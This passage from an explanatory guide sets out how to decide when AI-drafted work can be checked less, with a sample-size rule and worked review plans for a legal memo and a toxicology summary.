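Most of these models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may find more errors. A firm can test a current model in an afternoon, using errors the firm has planted in drafts.

### How many clean drafts justify checking less

A reviewer can reasonably stop checking when the draft error rate is below q†, the level at which even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time. To show this with 95% confidence, she needs a run of fully checked drafts with no errors. Lijo gives the number as:

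k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q†) ≈ 3/q†

With a q† of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts. They all have to be for the same kind of task, and the count starts again when the model changes.

A lawyer who writes two AI-assisted memos a week would need more than three years to collect 352 drafts, and by then the vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model. A tool whose true error rate was half of q† would still have only a 22% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. After one error, the lawyer would need about 560 drafts in total to reach the same confidence.

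The drafts also have to be free of all errors, including any she missed. If her full check finds only 80% of errors, she needs about 440 drafts in which she finds none.

The rule is more useful for documents that a company produces in bulk, such as patient narratives. Checking 352 narratives at 30 minutes each would take 176 hours, which is practical if there are 20,000 to write. The company should choose the 352 at random and keep auditing a small sample afterward, because the model may change without notice.

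Quick checks are the hardest to justify dropping. Looking up a citation takes a minute, while dealing with a missed invented case can take 10 hours. If fixing one caught in review takes 10 minutes, as before, the lookup is worthwhile unless fewer than one citation in 590 is invented. Showing that the rate is that low would take nearly 1,800 checked citations with none invented, and possibly more, because errors in the same draft tend to occur together.

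### A review plan for a legal memo

Suppose the clothing company's lawyer asks an AI system for a memo on whether her client can enforce the order for 400 jackets. The draft cites 12 decisions and quotes six of them, and its conclusion depends on four. She should check it differently for an internal note than for advice the client will act on. The times below, in minutes, are rough guesses based on the earlier estimates for each kind of citation check.

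| Check | Errors it targets | Internal note | Client advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the issues from the client's documents and the full statute, then compare the list with the draft | Omissions and wrong assumptions | 20 | 20 |
| Look up all 12 citations with software, and search for any missing ones by hand | Invented cases | 5 | 5 |
| Search the decisions for the six quotations | Invented quotations | 12 | 12 |
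| Run all 12 decisions through a citator | Overturned cases | 24 | 24 |
| Read the relevant parts of the four decisions that matter most | Misdescribed cases | 60 | 60 |
| Check the other eight decisions | Misdescribed cases | 15, reading only those an AI checker flags | 120, reading all of them |
| Have a colleague answer the main question without seeing the draft | Shared blind spots | 0 | 30 |
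| Recheck every sentence changed during the review | New errors | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **2 hours 21 minutes** | **4 hours 36 minutes** |

She writes the list before she reads the draft, because she can't forget the draft once she has read it. Next she looks up the decisions, so that she doesn't spend time on any that don't exist or don't support anything in the memo. If she finds an invented case, she should research that point again instead of just deleting the citation, because the claim may also be false. She should then read all 12 decisions, even for the internal note, because an invented case is good reason to think the draft is worse than usual.

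If the memo becomes a court brief, she should treat it like client advice, and also check every page number and anything the court's rules require. For an internal note, skipping the eight remaining decisions saves almost two hours, but a wrong description could stay in the file and end up in a brief if someone later turns the note into one. She can reduce that risk by marking which decisions she has read.

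### A review plan for a regulatory summary

A toxicology summary needs a different plan because its sources are already known and its worst errors are often omissions. Suppose an AI system drafts one from 20 animal study reports, and the company will use six of the studies to choose the first human dose. These times are also rough guesses.

| Check | Errors it targets | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops the draft if a study lacks a required item, such as the dose formulation analysis, the group sizes or the control results, and a writer fills the gaps | Predictable omissions | 2 |
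| A toxicologist lists the main findings of all 20 studies before opening the draft, then compares | Missing or buried findings | 5 |
| Two people separately copy the key doses and safety values from the six most important reports, and software compares both lists with the draft | Wrong values | 4 |
| A writer opens the source of every other result, checking both the number and the direction of the effect | Wrong or reversed results | 5 |
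| An AI checker compares the draft with one study at a time, and a writer investigates its warnings | Remaining contradictions | 2 |
| A writer checks one in five descriptions of methods and equipment | Minor errors | 0.5 |
| Software compares the final text with the checked version, and a writer verifies any changes | New errors | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **19** |

The values that determine the first human dose get the most careful check. Two matching lists can confirm that a number is in the report, but not that the draft interprets it correctly. The toxicologist has to decide whether the term "no observed adverse effect level" is appropriate for that study. This check would have caught AutoIND's misuse of the term.

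The required items cover omissions the company already knows about, and the toxicologist's list is meant to catch any others. If the writer finds an error in the sample of methods, someone should check the rest.

A company that prepares many summaries could test this plan by planting errors in copies of earlier ones and having its reviewers check them. If the reviewers caught the wrong doses but missed the omitted liver findings, the company could take some of the five hours spent tracing results and spend them on the toxicologist's list instead.
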